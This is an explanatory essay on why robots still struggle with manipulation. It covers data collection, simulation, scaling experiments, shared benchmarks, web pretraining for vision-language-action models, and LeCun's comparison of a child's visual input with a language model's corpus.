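Video costs almost nothing to collect. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, including many people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry. Software can roughly track a hand in these videos, but a flat image doesn't show exactly how far the hand is from the camera, and a small error in that distance can make a robot's fingers miss the object. Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to solve this problem in the foreseeable future.

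Robots already in commercial use could record everything they do, and their customers would cover the cost. Companies run thousands of robots but save little of the data, partly because a robot that makes the same weld all day produces almost no variety. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, builds machines that sort packages, which differ in size, weight and stiffness. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data, or about seven seconds per package. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person steps in. A company has to build a robot worth buying before it can collect any data this way, and the data then covers mostly the task for which customers bought the robot.

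| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg's estimate) | 876 million | 100,000 |
| YouTube (Goldberg's estimate) | 307 million | 35,000 |
| GEN-1, wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| Ambi Robotics, package sorting | 193,000 | 22 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | over 100,000 | over 11 |
| Largest teleoperated set known to Goldberg in 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 |

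### Simulation, and why it suits walking

A simulated robot can practice day and night without breaking anything, and every force and position is known because the computer calculates them. Simulation works well for walking. A program gives the simulated robot a score for moving forward without falling, and reinforcement learning gradually improves its steps. Goldberg reports that simulation also works for flying and even backflips, although he cautions that the results carry over to real robots only in some cases.

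The same method is notoriously unreliable for manipulation. Goldberg explains that manipulation depends on contacts that keep changing, small deformations of the material, and friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. A walking robot is easier to simulate because its designers know the weight and shape of its parts, and its feet touch the ground at only a few places. If a foot lands a millimeter off, the robot can correct for it with the next step. A shirt is harder to simulate because it can crumple in countless ways, and each fold changes where the cloth touches itself.

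Robots walk better than they fold shirts, even though web text contains as little about the forces in a walking robot's knees as about the forces in folding a shirt. The lack of an online record therefore can't fully explain why they fold badly. Developers can simulate the missing experience of walking, much as they produce practice in programming by running tests, but they have no accurate, easily produced substitute for experience of manipulation.

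Simulation can still help to specify a task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes recording a demonstration in simulation and giving it to a model trained without simulated data. The company reports that, for a subset of tasks, a real robot then carried out the task with objects in new positions. Presumably the simulated recording only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned from real recordings how objects behave when touched.

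### What happens when developers add data

If missing recordings are the main obstacle, adding them should make robots better. Xiaomi's experiments test this most directly. The researchers pretrained the same model of about 5 billion parameters on different amounts of data from handheld grippers, then gave every version the same further training on robot data. They tested each version on storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa, in rooms that were new to it.

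| Pretraining on handheld-gripper data | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The model without this pretraining never managed the shoes, while the one with 20,000 hours succeeded 75% of the time. These results are good evidence that recordings of movement supply something the model can't get elsewhere. Returns diminished, with the first 2,500 hours adding 27 percentage points and the last 10,000 only 6. A larger model with about 10 billion parameters reached 79%. The experiment covered only four tasks and used about a fifth of Xiaomi's data, because the full amount would have required too much computing.

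Generalist AI claims that the improvement follows a formula similar to those for language models. For its GEN-0 model, trained on 270,000 hours, the error on a new task after further training was

*L*(*D*) = (*D*꜀/*D*)^α

where *D* is the number of recorded movements in pretraining and *D*꜀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to learn. The error measures how far the predicted movement is from the recorded one, which is not the same as how often a robot finishes the job. But the company also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and models with more pretraining succeeded more often.

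GEN-1, announced in April 2026, has the most impressive results. On a selection of tasks, models without pretraining had an average success rate of 19%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1, with about an hour of robot data per task. One robot folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, but a robot that succeeds only 96.6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that, so the streak alone doesn't show that failures are extremely rare. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist AI changed the algorithms, the computing power and the use of reinforcement learning, among other things, as well as the amount of data, so the jump from 64% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of data alone. The company says that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs require a success rate above 99%.

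With GEN-1.5, the company tested how little new data a task requires. It put one recording of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's input, without further training, and the robot then attempted the task. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small training adjustments on five minutes of demonstrations raised this to 83%. Those adjustments changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests the model had already learned most of what it needed. In one trial, a robot trained to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush received a banana in place of the brush and used the banana to sweep.

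If these results hold up, a large amount of varied experience would teach a robot what tasks have in common, and a short demonstration would teach it the rest. Developers would not have to record every task at length. But the release doesn't give the total hours of training data, so outsiders can't tell how much experience this took.

### Shared and independent tests

A company that reports its own results can choose the tasks, the objects and which day's results to publish. Shared benchmarks limit these choices. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with more than 600 hours of human demonstrations and 1,600 hours of synthetic ones. Xiaomi's new model had an average success rate of 57.4% on the 50 test tasks, compared with 46.6% for the previous best. (The introduction to Xiaomi's paper gives 57.6%, but the scores for the task groups average 57.4%.)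 Its success rate was 80.2% on tasks that require a single skill, 57.1% on familiar combinations and 32.1% on combinations absent from its training. Xiaomi tested its own model, and a simulated kitchen has the same problems with contact as any other simulation.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding independent evidence. This academic project, which bars companies from helping to run its official tests, tested ten models on real two-armed robots. Each model attempted each of 18 tasks ten times, and three evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which model was in control. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed the task in 12.8% of its attempts. On one of the three types of robot, it stacked bowls in six of ten attempts, but it never plugged in a charger or capped a pen.

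Expert operators completed every attempt when they controlled the same robots remotely, so the arms and grippers were good enough for these tasks. The models lacked the ability to control them. The operators had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data, so a beginner would probably have done worse.

In simulation, Chen and colleagues compared 30 models with experts using virtual reality. Xiaomi later ran its new model on the same test and reported higher scores in most categories.

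| Type of task | Best of the 30 models | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed objects, lighting and clutter | 9.3% | 17.0% | 87.8% |
| Precise movements | 12.0% | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | 14.9% | 23.7% | 74.3% |
| Remembering what happened earlier | 12.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% |
| Instructions not used in training | 1.7% | 3.6% | 79.8% |
| Average for a single model | 8.8% | 13.9% | 76.0% |

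Precise movements were also the hardest for people. This may be because such work depends on touch, or because the simulation was inaccurate. The models did far worse than people even on tasks that depend more on memory or on understanding an instruction, so missing information about force can't be the only problem. They also did much worse when the scene changed. The model with the highest overall average scored 22.0 points out of 100 in familiar scenes and 1.6 when the researchers changed the background, lighting and objects.

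π0.5's 12.8% is hard to reconcile with GEN-1's 99%, especially as both results depend on about an hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 had far more general pretraining and was also trained with reinforcement learning, but Generalist AI chose the tasks it was tested on. RoboDojo's published results don't include any of Generalist AI's models, so no one has compared the two under the same conditions. Scores also vary greatly between tests. π0.5 averages 12.8% on RoboDojo's real robots, 16.9% on RoboCasa365 and 28.0% on RoboLab, a simulated test run by NVIDIA.

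On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard in November 2026, a system called AMP1 ranked first with 86.0%, and the next system had 57.1%. AMP1's label, "Agentic LM", suggests a language model that directs other software instead of a single network that turns images into movements. The best vision-language-action model had 49.2%. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks models much as *RoboArena* (2025) does with real robots. In RoboArena, evaluators at several institutions compare two models on a task of their choice without knowing which is which. The similarity between the two rankings supports RoboLab's ordering of models, but it doesn't mean that AMP1 would complete 86% of tasks in a real kitchen.

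Results from small numbers of trials also call for caution. NVIDIA warns that a success rate alone gives almost no indication of how reliable it is. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tests models on 30 tasks with real robots and publishes its videos and movement recordings, so others can at least check what counted as a success.

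### Will data solve robotics?

Six roboticists debated this question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Science Robotics* published the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), alongside an editorial by Goldberg.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for learning from data. Rus said physics provides clean models of controlled settings, but their assumptions fail in an ordinary home. She added that no one can derive a method for folding laundry from first principles. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers previously had to code by hand.

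Leslie Kaelbling (also of MIT), Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard pointed out that real-world data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so more data without an underlying structure may produce a brittle robot. Park argued that physics already describes motion and force, and that a robot learning only from examples can't fully recover this knowledge. Animesh Garg favored combining models with data. He described robots trained on raw data alone that struggled with unusual cases a physical model could have predicted.

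The two sides mostly disagree about rare situations. A developer can try to record enough of them, or give the robot equations that also apply to situations nobody recorded. Results since the debate partly support both sides. Xiaomi's experiment shows clear gains from data in unfamiliar rooms, but RoboDojo's scores collapsed in changed scenes, which is the brittleness Billard described. On RoboLab, two small systems that apparently combine motion planning with learned models scored 42.3% and 34.4%. Both beat π0.5, which has about ten times as many parameters, but scored lower than the best models that use only learning.

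Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees about how soon that will happen and what to do until then. He recommends "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate parts of the program handle separate problems. For example, a learned model might choose where to grip a package, while geometry gives the joint angles that bring the gripper there and a planner finds a path that avoids the shelf. Engineers can test or replace each part on its own, so they can make the robot reliable enough to sell. The data it collects at work then makes it better at its job and prepares it for similar ones. This is how Ambi's machines moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

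Goldberg's stake in Ambi gives him a commercial reason to favor this route. It is also unclear how much learning one job helps a robot with another; years of sorting packages may teach it little about handling shirts. Wearable devices, which his editorial doesn't discuss, have already produced more hours of data than Ambi's machines, and from a much wider range of activities. But they record people's successes and mistakes, whereas a working robot records its own, including the dropped packages it most needs to learn from.

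*Maybe Data Really is All You Need* argues for data but expects recordings made by people to reach a limit, after which robots would have to improve through their own practice. Tedrake thinks that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that solving it may take decades. The hours of recorded movement also don't include everything a robot can learn from. Xiaomi's model was trained on text and images before it received any gripper recordings, and such training can teach a model what a shirt looks like and which part is the sleeve.

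## What robots gain from web text and images

Most vision-language-action models, like Xiaomi's, start with pretraining on text and images. This probably helps with some parts of a robot's job more than others. Suppose a carton of eggs, a can of tomatoes and a bag of rice stand next to an open shopping bag, and someone tells a robot to "put the fragile item on top".

| What the robot needs | Could web text and images supply it? |
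|---|---|
| Which object is the carton of eggs | Yes, from labeled photographs |
| That eggs break more easily than cans or rice | Yes, people often write about it |
| That "on top" means packing the eggs last | Probably, from advice about packing |
| Where the carton is and where it would fit | Partly, since a photograph shows positions but not exact distances |
| How to move the arm over the edge of the bag | No, this takes recorded movements |
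| How hard to grip the cardboard | No, this takes data on force, or practice |
| When to let go | No, for the same reason |

These answers are only guesses from what each kind of record contains. Experiments have tested some of them.

### From pictures and words to a movement

The approach goes back to the RT-2 model, which Brohan and colleagues introduced in 2023. RT-2 expressed movements as language tokens, so a vision-language model could produce them the way it produces words (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *VLM4VLA*, 2026). *VLA-0* (2025) shows how simple this can be, with an unmodified vision-language model that writes each movement as a row of whole numbers.

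Most newer designs add a separate part for movement. A good example is the model that researchers at the Toyota Research Institute built for the largest study of mixed training data, which they presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, describe how it works:

1. Two cameras film the table and one on each arm films the gripper.
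2. PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, processes the four pictures and the instruction.
3. The researchers add one extra token after the instruction. The numbers that PaliGemma computes at that position summarize the scene and the request.
4. A smaller network, the action head, turns the summary into a plan for the next 1.6 seconds. The plan has 16 steps and gives the position, angle and opening of both grippers at each.
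5. The real robot makes new plans continuously, each taking about 0.15 seconds, and follows the average of the latest four. Without the averaging, it moved in jerks.

Like Xiaomi's model, the action head refines random numbers into a movement. For training, the researchers take a recorded movement *A* and random numbers ε, and blend them:

*A*_τ = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and must predict *A* − ε, the whole distance from the random numbers to the real movement. If the gripper moved 4 centimeters and the random number is −2, the halfway blend is 1 and the correct answer is 6. When the robot is working, the network starts from new random numbers and adds its predictions in small steps.

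A web example has no movement to predict. It typically consists of a picture, a question and a written answer, and the model learns the answer by predicting tokens. Lin and colleagues add the two penalties together:

*L* = *L*(movement) + 0.02 × *L*(text)

Each example counts only toward the penalties that apply to it. In a batch of 128 examples, about 115 come from the robot and 13 from the picture questions. The robot got worse at familiar tasks when the researchers raised the share or weight of the text, and it lost much of the benefit on new tasks when they lowered either too far.

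### Which added data helped

The study started with 523 hours of teleoperation on one type of two-armed robot. The researchers then added other kinds of data, separately and together, for a total of about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million examples that pair images with text. They compared 89 trained models in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

| Added data | Effect on new tasks, changed scenes and instructions |
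|---|---|
| 28 million questions and answers about pictures | Improved all three |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Improved all three |
| 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots | Improved all three |
| Human video, described in words | Improved all three |
| Human video, converted into movement codes | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
| The robot's own movements, converted into codes | No significant benefit, and one version did worse on new tasks |

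None of the additions significantly changed success on familiar tasks. The most useful ones all combined images with text. Human video helped when it was described in sentences such as "right hand insert the plush down into the box", but the same kind of footage hardly helped when it was converted into codes for the movement. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote those sentences, so they may also have added some knowledge from the web.

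Lin and colleagues then trained one model on all the useful additions. They report that it outperformed the model trained on robot data alone by 36.4%, 45.3% and 22.8% on three tests. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, so the table gives two possible scores for the robot-only model.

| Test | All useful data | Robot data only, if points | Robot data only, if relative |
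|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in simulation (success) | 72.6% | 36.2% | 53.2% |
| Following instructions on a real robot (share of task completed) | 69.4% | 24.1% | 47.8% |
| Long real tasks after 200 demonstrations each (share of task completed) | 90.2% | 67.4% | 73.5% |

The gains are large on either reading. But the picture questions came from RoboPoint and RefSpatial, two collections made for robotics that ask a model to point to places or judge where things are, and these are quite different from ordinary web pages. Also, every model in the study started from PaliGemma 2, which already had web pretraining, so the results show what more images and text added, not what the original pretraining was worth.

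### Naming the eggs and gripping them

The instruction test supports the first rows of the shopping-bag table. The robot had to move one of six to eight objects in front of it. Some instructions replaced the object's name with a description, such as "the handle with soft bristles" for a brush. Others named objects that never appeared in the robot's own recordings. Picture questions and descriptions of human video helped more with these unfamiliar objects than descriptions of the robot's recordings did. This fits the explanation that the robot learned to recognize the objects from images and already knew how to pick things up.

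The scoring also favored recognition. A robot got partial credit for reaching within 10 centimeters of the right object, even if it then failed to grasp it, so a robot that found the right objects but handled them badly could score fairly well.

There is less evidence on ordering steps. One of the new simulated tasks was to put an apple and then a pear on a plate, but the published gain is an average over eight tasks, so it doesn't show how much this one improved. Lin and colleagues also had models write a description of the next movement before making it. This never worked better than using the descriptions only in training and sometimes worked worse. They suspect their tasks were too direct to need it, since earlier studies that found a benefit used tasks with more planning. Packing a whole bag of groceries would be a better test.

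The long tasks required precise movements, such as screwing a cap onto a bottle or putting a wine glass upside down in a rack. The robot-only model often failed to line up the cap, while the model trained on all the useful data lined it up consistently. That model had trained on 1,150 hours of data from other robots as well as on images and text, and either could explain the improvement.

Neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues tests force directly. Both gave their models only images and an instruction, whereas the usual design, according to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), also takes in the robot's joint positions. A robot limited to images and an instruction can detect that the carton is slipping only if a later image shows it.

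One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests a limit to what robots gain from web text and images. They gave nine vision-language models the same robot training and tested them in simulation. All nine succeeded in at least 75% of trials with an eggplant and at least 70% with a spoon, but seven never stacked one cube on another. All nine could presumably recognize a cube, so the problem was probably the precise placement and release. An inaccurate simulation of contact could also have contributed.

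### Taking the web away

To find out what web pretraining contributes, Zhang and colleagues erased it from three vision-language models by replacing all their parameters with random numbers. They then gave these models the same robot training as the originals and compared them on two tests. In Calvin, the robot gets five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. In SimplerEnv, a model trains on recordings from real robots and then works in a simulation.

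| Model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, random start | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

Without web pretraining, the models lost more than half their score on both tests. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports the same kind of result on all its benchmarks, again with the movement part and the training procedure unchanged.

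This is the strongest evidence that web data helps robots move, though it probably overstates how much they depend on it. Nobody with only a small set of robot recordings would choose a network with billions of parameters, and a smaller one might do better from a random start. The experiment also removes everything learned in pretraining at once. A model with random parameters doesn't know what an eggplant is, and it also can't pick out edges or tell an object from its shadow. Pretraining on unlabeled photographs might restore much of that basic visual ability without any text.

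Web pretraining is not enough either. Every version of Xiaomi's model had it, and the version without gripper recordings still failed most of its attempts.

### What web-trained vision lacks

Zhang and colleagues also examined which part of a vision-language model has to change for robot work. They first froze the vision encoder, which turns pictures into numbers for the rest of the model, so that it stayed as web training had left it. PaliGemma's score on SimplerEnv fell from 55% to 13%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 48% to 24%. Freezing the numbers that represent individual words made little difference. They conclude that vision is the main bottleneck, although they didn't try freezing the whole language part.

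One possible reason is that simulated scenes look unlike photographs. To check, they trained another model, Qwen3-VL, to predict robot movements from real camera images before the main robot training, during which they kept the encoder fixed. The final score was 27.6% without this extra stage, 28.0% when the encoder was also fixed during it, and 45.7% when the encoder was free to change. The images were real in both versions of the extra stage, so the difference must come from what the encoder learned about movement. Writing a caption only requires knowing that there is a carton in the bag, while lifting the carton out also requires knowing the exact angle of its edge.

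This may be why a model that answers questions well doesn't always control a robot well. The correlation between the nine models' general ability and their robot scores was 0.84 on Calvin but slightly negative on SimplerEnv and on a third test, Libero. The measure of general ability was rough, because it was based on different benchmarks for different models. However, *StarVLA-α* reports that stronger vision-language models generally make better robot models.

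The two main studies got different results with RoboPoint. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on RoboPoint and improved the model's pointing by about 20%, but its Calvin score fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.78. In the Toyota study, RoboPoint and RefSpatial together helped. This may be because Qwen2.5-VL had already learned to answer many kinds of questions about pictures, while the version of PaliGemma 2 in the Toyota study had not and so had more to gain.

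How much the training changes a model may also matter. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training, which adjusts every parameter, with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the old ones unchanged. LoRA gave the more reliable starting point for robot training. The paper concludes that changing the original model too much can destroy some of what makes it useful.

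### Forgetting the web

Robot training itself can sharply lower a model's scores on questions about images. The Toyota researchers trained PaliGemma 2 on robot data alone, then tested it outside the robot on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Its score dropped from 31.7 to 0.06. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot training lowered another model's score on POPE, also an image test, from 88.9% to 0.04%.

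These numbers exaggerate the loss of knowledge. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a picture, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero means the model had almost stopped giving usable answers. It may still have recognized the eggs without being able to write "yes".

Researchers disagree about whether mixing in other data prevents this loss. With picture questions in the mix, the Toyota model scored 57.7 on GQA, well above its starting score. But its score on MME, another picture-question test, fell from 702 to 88 and recovered only after the researchers added more kinds of text. *TwinBrainVLA* reports that even an equal mix of robot data and general picture questions did not prevent the loss. Mixing may mostly protect abilities similar to those in the added examples.

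Other remedies change the format of the training data or the model's parameters. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, blame the forgetting on the difference between robot data and web data. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, so that the new examples resemble the web data, and then train with LoRA. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) restores language abilities after robot training by merging the parameters of two existing models, without retraining either one. Giagnorio and colleagues used similar arithmetic to restore a coding model's ability to follow instructions.

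Forgetting matters even to someone who only wants a robot to pack groceries. A robot trained on eggs and cans may handle both well, but if it has forgotten the rest of what it learned about objects, it may not treat a box of glass ornaments as fragile.

### A model without the web

Generalist AI's GEN-1 appears to contradict all this, since its reported success rates are among the highest of any robot model, yet the company describes it in *Beyond World Models* as "trained from scratch" on the company's own recordings of physical interaction. This probably means that training began with random parameters instead of those of an existing vision-language model. GEN-1 had still trained on the recordings from wearable devices before it controlled a robot.

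According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model, because many components besides the model's parameters contribute to its performance. "From scratch" describes how the company trained the model, so another component, such as one that reads instructions, may have learned from text.

The company's main comparison can't show how much web data helps, because the lowest-scoring models had no pretraining at all, on either web data or movements. To test that, the company would have to train a second GEN-1, starting from a vision-language model and using the same recordings.

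The results also depend on the tasks. The Robot Report lists packing blocks, folding boxes, putting phones into cases and servicing robot vacuums. The robot repeated each task at least a hundred times without a break. Such work depends on grip and timing, and the robot hardly needs an instruction once it has started. If the company's figures are right, a robot can learn to do this work very reliably without starting from a vision-language model. But the figures are little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar objects or wording, where the Toyota model gained most from images and text. Generalist AI itself credits vision-language pretraining with "semantic generalization", which in the shopping-bag example would mean knowing that "the fragile item" refers to the eggs.

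## A child's experience compared with a language model's corpus

GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of recordings, about 30 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child would probably cope better with an unfamiliar bag of groceries. Yann LeCun thinks children learn so much because they watch the world and act on it, while language models learn mostly from text about it. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, now chairs AMI, a company developing AI meant to learn more as a child does.

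He supports this view with a calculation that by the age of four, a child has seen about 50 times as much data as the largest language models. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* uses the figure to help explain why household robots are still rare.

### Where the factor of 50 comes from

LeCun gave the main steps in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copies out a version that also includes the number of nerve fibers:

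1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers. If a fiber carries 10 bytes a second, two eyes deliver 20 million bytes (20 MB) a second.
3. In four years that comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁵.
4. The largest language models train on about 10¹³ tokens. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
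5. Dividing 10¹⁵ by 2 × 10¹³ gives 50.

A person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to finish the language model's corpus. On these assumptions, a small child's eyes take in the same number of bytes in less than a month.

Two bytes can store a token's number in a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. A token stored as ordinary letters takes about four bytes, which would cut the ratio to about 25. The figure of 10 bytes per fiber affects the ratio more.

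For *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured this rate in guinea pigs. They showed natural motion to the animals' retinas and recorded the cells whose fibers form the optic nerve. Each cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average, depending on its type, which is about one byte instead of ten. A human retina has about ten times as many of these cells as a guinea pig's, which would give it roughly the speed of an early Ethernet connection. Even this is probably too high, because they treated every cell as independent, and neighboring cells carry some of the same information.

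Zheng and Meister (2024) give a higher estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. According to Discover's *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out*, they assume that a nerve cell fires up to 50 times a second and that each firing carries 2 bits. That makes 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, a second per cell, which is close to LeCun's number. But 50 is a maximum, and the guinea pig cells averaged only about 3 to 10 firings a second. *The restless brain* gives a much lower figure for the whole retina, a million bits a second, of which only 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex.

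The table doubles each one-eye estimate to cover both eyes, and compares four years of seeing with two corpus sizes. The larger corpus size, 10¹⁴ bytes, is LeCun's more recent figure.

| Where the data is counted | Both eyes, per second | Four years, in bytes | Ratio to 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text | Ratio to 10¹⁴ bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light receptors (Zheng and Meister) | 400 MB | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1,200 | 230 |
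| Optic nerve (LeCun, 2024) | 20 MB | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 | 12 |
| Optic nerve (Koch and colleagues) | 2.2 MB | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 | 1.3 |
| Optic nerve (*The restless brain*) | 0.25 MB | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 0.0025 MB | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.007 | 0.001 |

In a 2026 talk covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun put both the child's data and the text at about 10¹⁴ bytes. He no longer claims that the child receives 50 times as much data as the text contains. gentic.news' *The Intelligence Gap* traces the text figure to a corpus of about 30 trillion words. His estimate for the corpus has risen fivefold, and his estimate for the child has fallen tenfold, to about one byte per second per optic nerve fiber.

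The comparison also leaves out training data other than text. GPT-6 Astra's training data includes video that lasts over 60 times as long as the child has been awake, though the model receives it partly as text.

### Predicting what happens next

LeCun kept his conclusion when the ratio fell from 50:1 to 1:1, so it can't depend much on the number of bytes. His better argument concerns what text leaves out, because people write for readers who already know how objects behave. The sentence "The cup fell off the table" omits how far the cup could slide over the edge before it tipped, and a million similar sentences wouldn't supply that distance. A child who has pushed many cups has a good idea of the distance before she can say "cup". LeCun concludes that a model cannot get this knowledge by predicting words and has to learn it by predicting what happens in the world, including the results of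 actions.

He calls a system that can do this a world model. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe it as a function from the present state of the world and a possible action to the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

With such a function, a robot could plan a task it had not seen before. It would try sequences of actions in the model, compare the results with the goal and carry out the sequence whose predicted result came closest. LeCun accepts that the learner's world could be simulated instead of physical.

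People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in about half an hour, but learning from video is harder than learning from text. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible video frame. If a camera turns toward an unseen corner of a room, a model can guess that there will be a wall but can't guess the carpet's pattern. A model that has to predict each pixel produces a blurry average.

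LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next scene. One network, the encoder *E*, turns each scene into a list of numbers. A second network, *P*, predicts the next list from the current one and the action. In simplified form, the penalty is

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

where *x* is the present scene, *a* the action and *y* the scene that follows. The encoder can leave out the carpet's pattern and keep the position of the cup. It could also bring the penalty to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, which would be useless, so developers need an additional rule to prevent this.

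The published results are promising but modest. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, tested models on pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A JEPA model's predictions were less accurate for the impossible videos, as they should be. Models that predicted pixels, and language models of the time that accepted video, did little better than chance. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, pretrained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Using this model and the planning method described above, robot arms in two laboratories picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in most attempts, a much easier task than capping a pen or folding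 a shirt.

LeCun is a co-author of both studies. In 2026 he said that AMI's video models, too, detect impossible events on screen, but The Next Web reports no scores. Detecting such events also falls far short of being able to control a hand.

Some independent evidence supports the idea of learning about the world without words. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that image models trained without any language now match those trained with it. They also found that adding images to a language-based system doesn't guarantee that it learns from them. In one experiment, they added a visual tag to every training picture to identify the robot's task. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already specified the task.

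### Redundancy, blindness and evolution

Visual input is much more repetitive than text, because most of what the eyes take in repeats what they took in a moment earlier. By LeCun's original figure, a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives more than a billion bytes but learns almost nothing new. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised this objection with LeCun and suggested that language already contains a compressed account of the world.

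LeCun answers that redundancy makes learning by prediction possible. If a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out on the other side, the two views are related, and a learner that predicts the second from the first has to learn something about balls. This is a good reply, but it also undermines the calculation, because if repetition is useful only for the regularities in it, the amount of data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child's experience looks tiny when measured by what people do instead of what they sense. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behavior expresses only about 10 bits a second, or 72 megabytes in 16,000 hours.

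Blind children provide a more direct test. A child born without sight gets nothing from the optic nerves, yet blindness alone doesn't prevent a child from learning to talk and reason. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* quotes a commenter who recommends including blind and deafblind people in any such comparison.

Her other senses supply far fewer bytes. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates from the 1980s of a million bits a second for touch and 100,000 each for hearing and smell. Over four waking years, these add up to about 9 trillion bytes, less than half of the text in LeCun's original calculation. The estimates are rough, and nobody has a modern one for touch as a whole. Still, a child evidently doesn't need even 10¹⁴ bytes to learn to reason.

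LeCun's broader claim still holds despite this objection, because a blind child pushes cups too and hears them break. She also learns a great deal from what people tell her, including how colors relate to one another. It is unclear how much language contributes to reasoning. Xie and Alanwar point out that adults who lose most of their language to brain damage can still do algebra and reason about other people's thoughts. But those adults learned these skills while they had language. Among deaf adults in Nicaragua, those who had learned only an early, simpler form of the country's new sign language as children did worse on tasks about other people's false beliefs.

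The 16,000 hours also leave out evolution. Pretraining usually starts from random numbers, while hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain. LeCun himself describes human intelligence as specialized for what helped the species survive. A child may therefore need less data than a model to learn the same things, and if so, giving a model a child's experience would not be enough.

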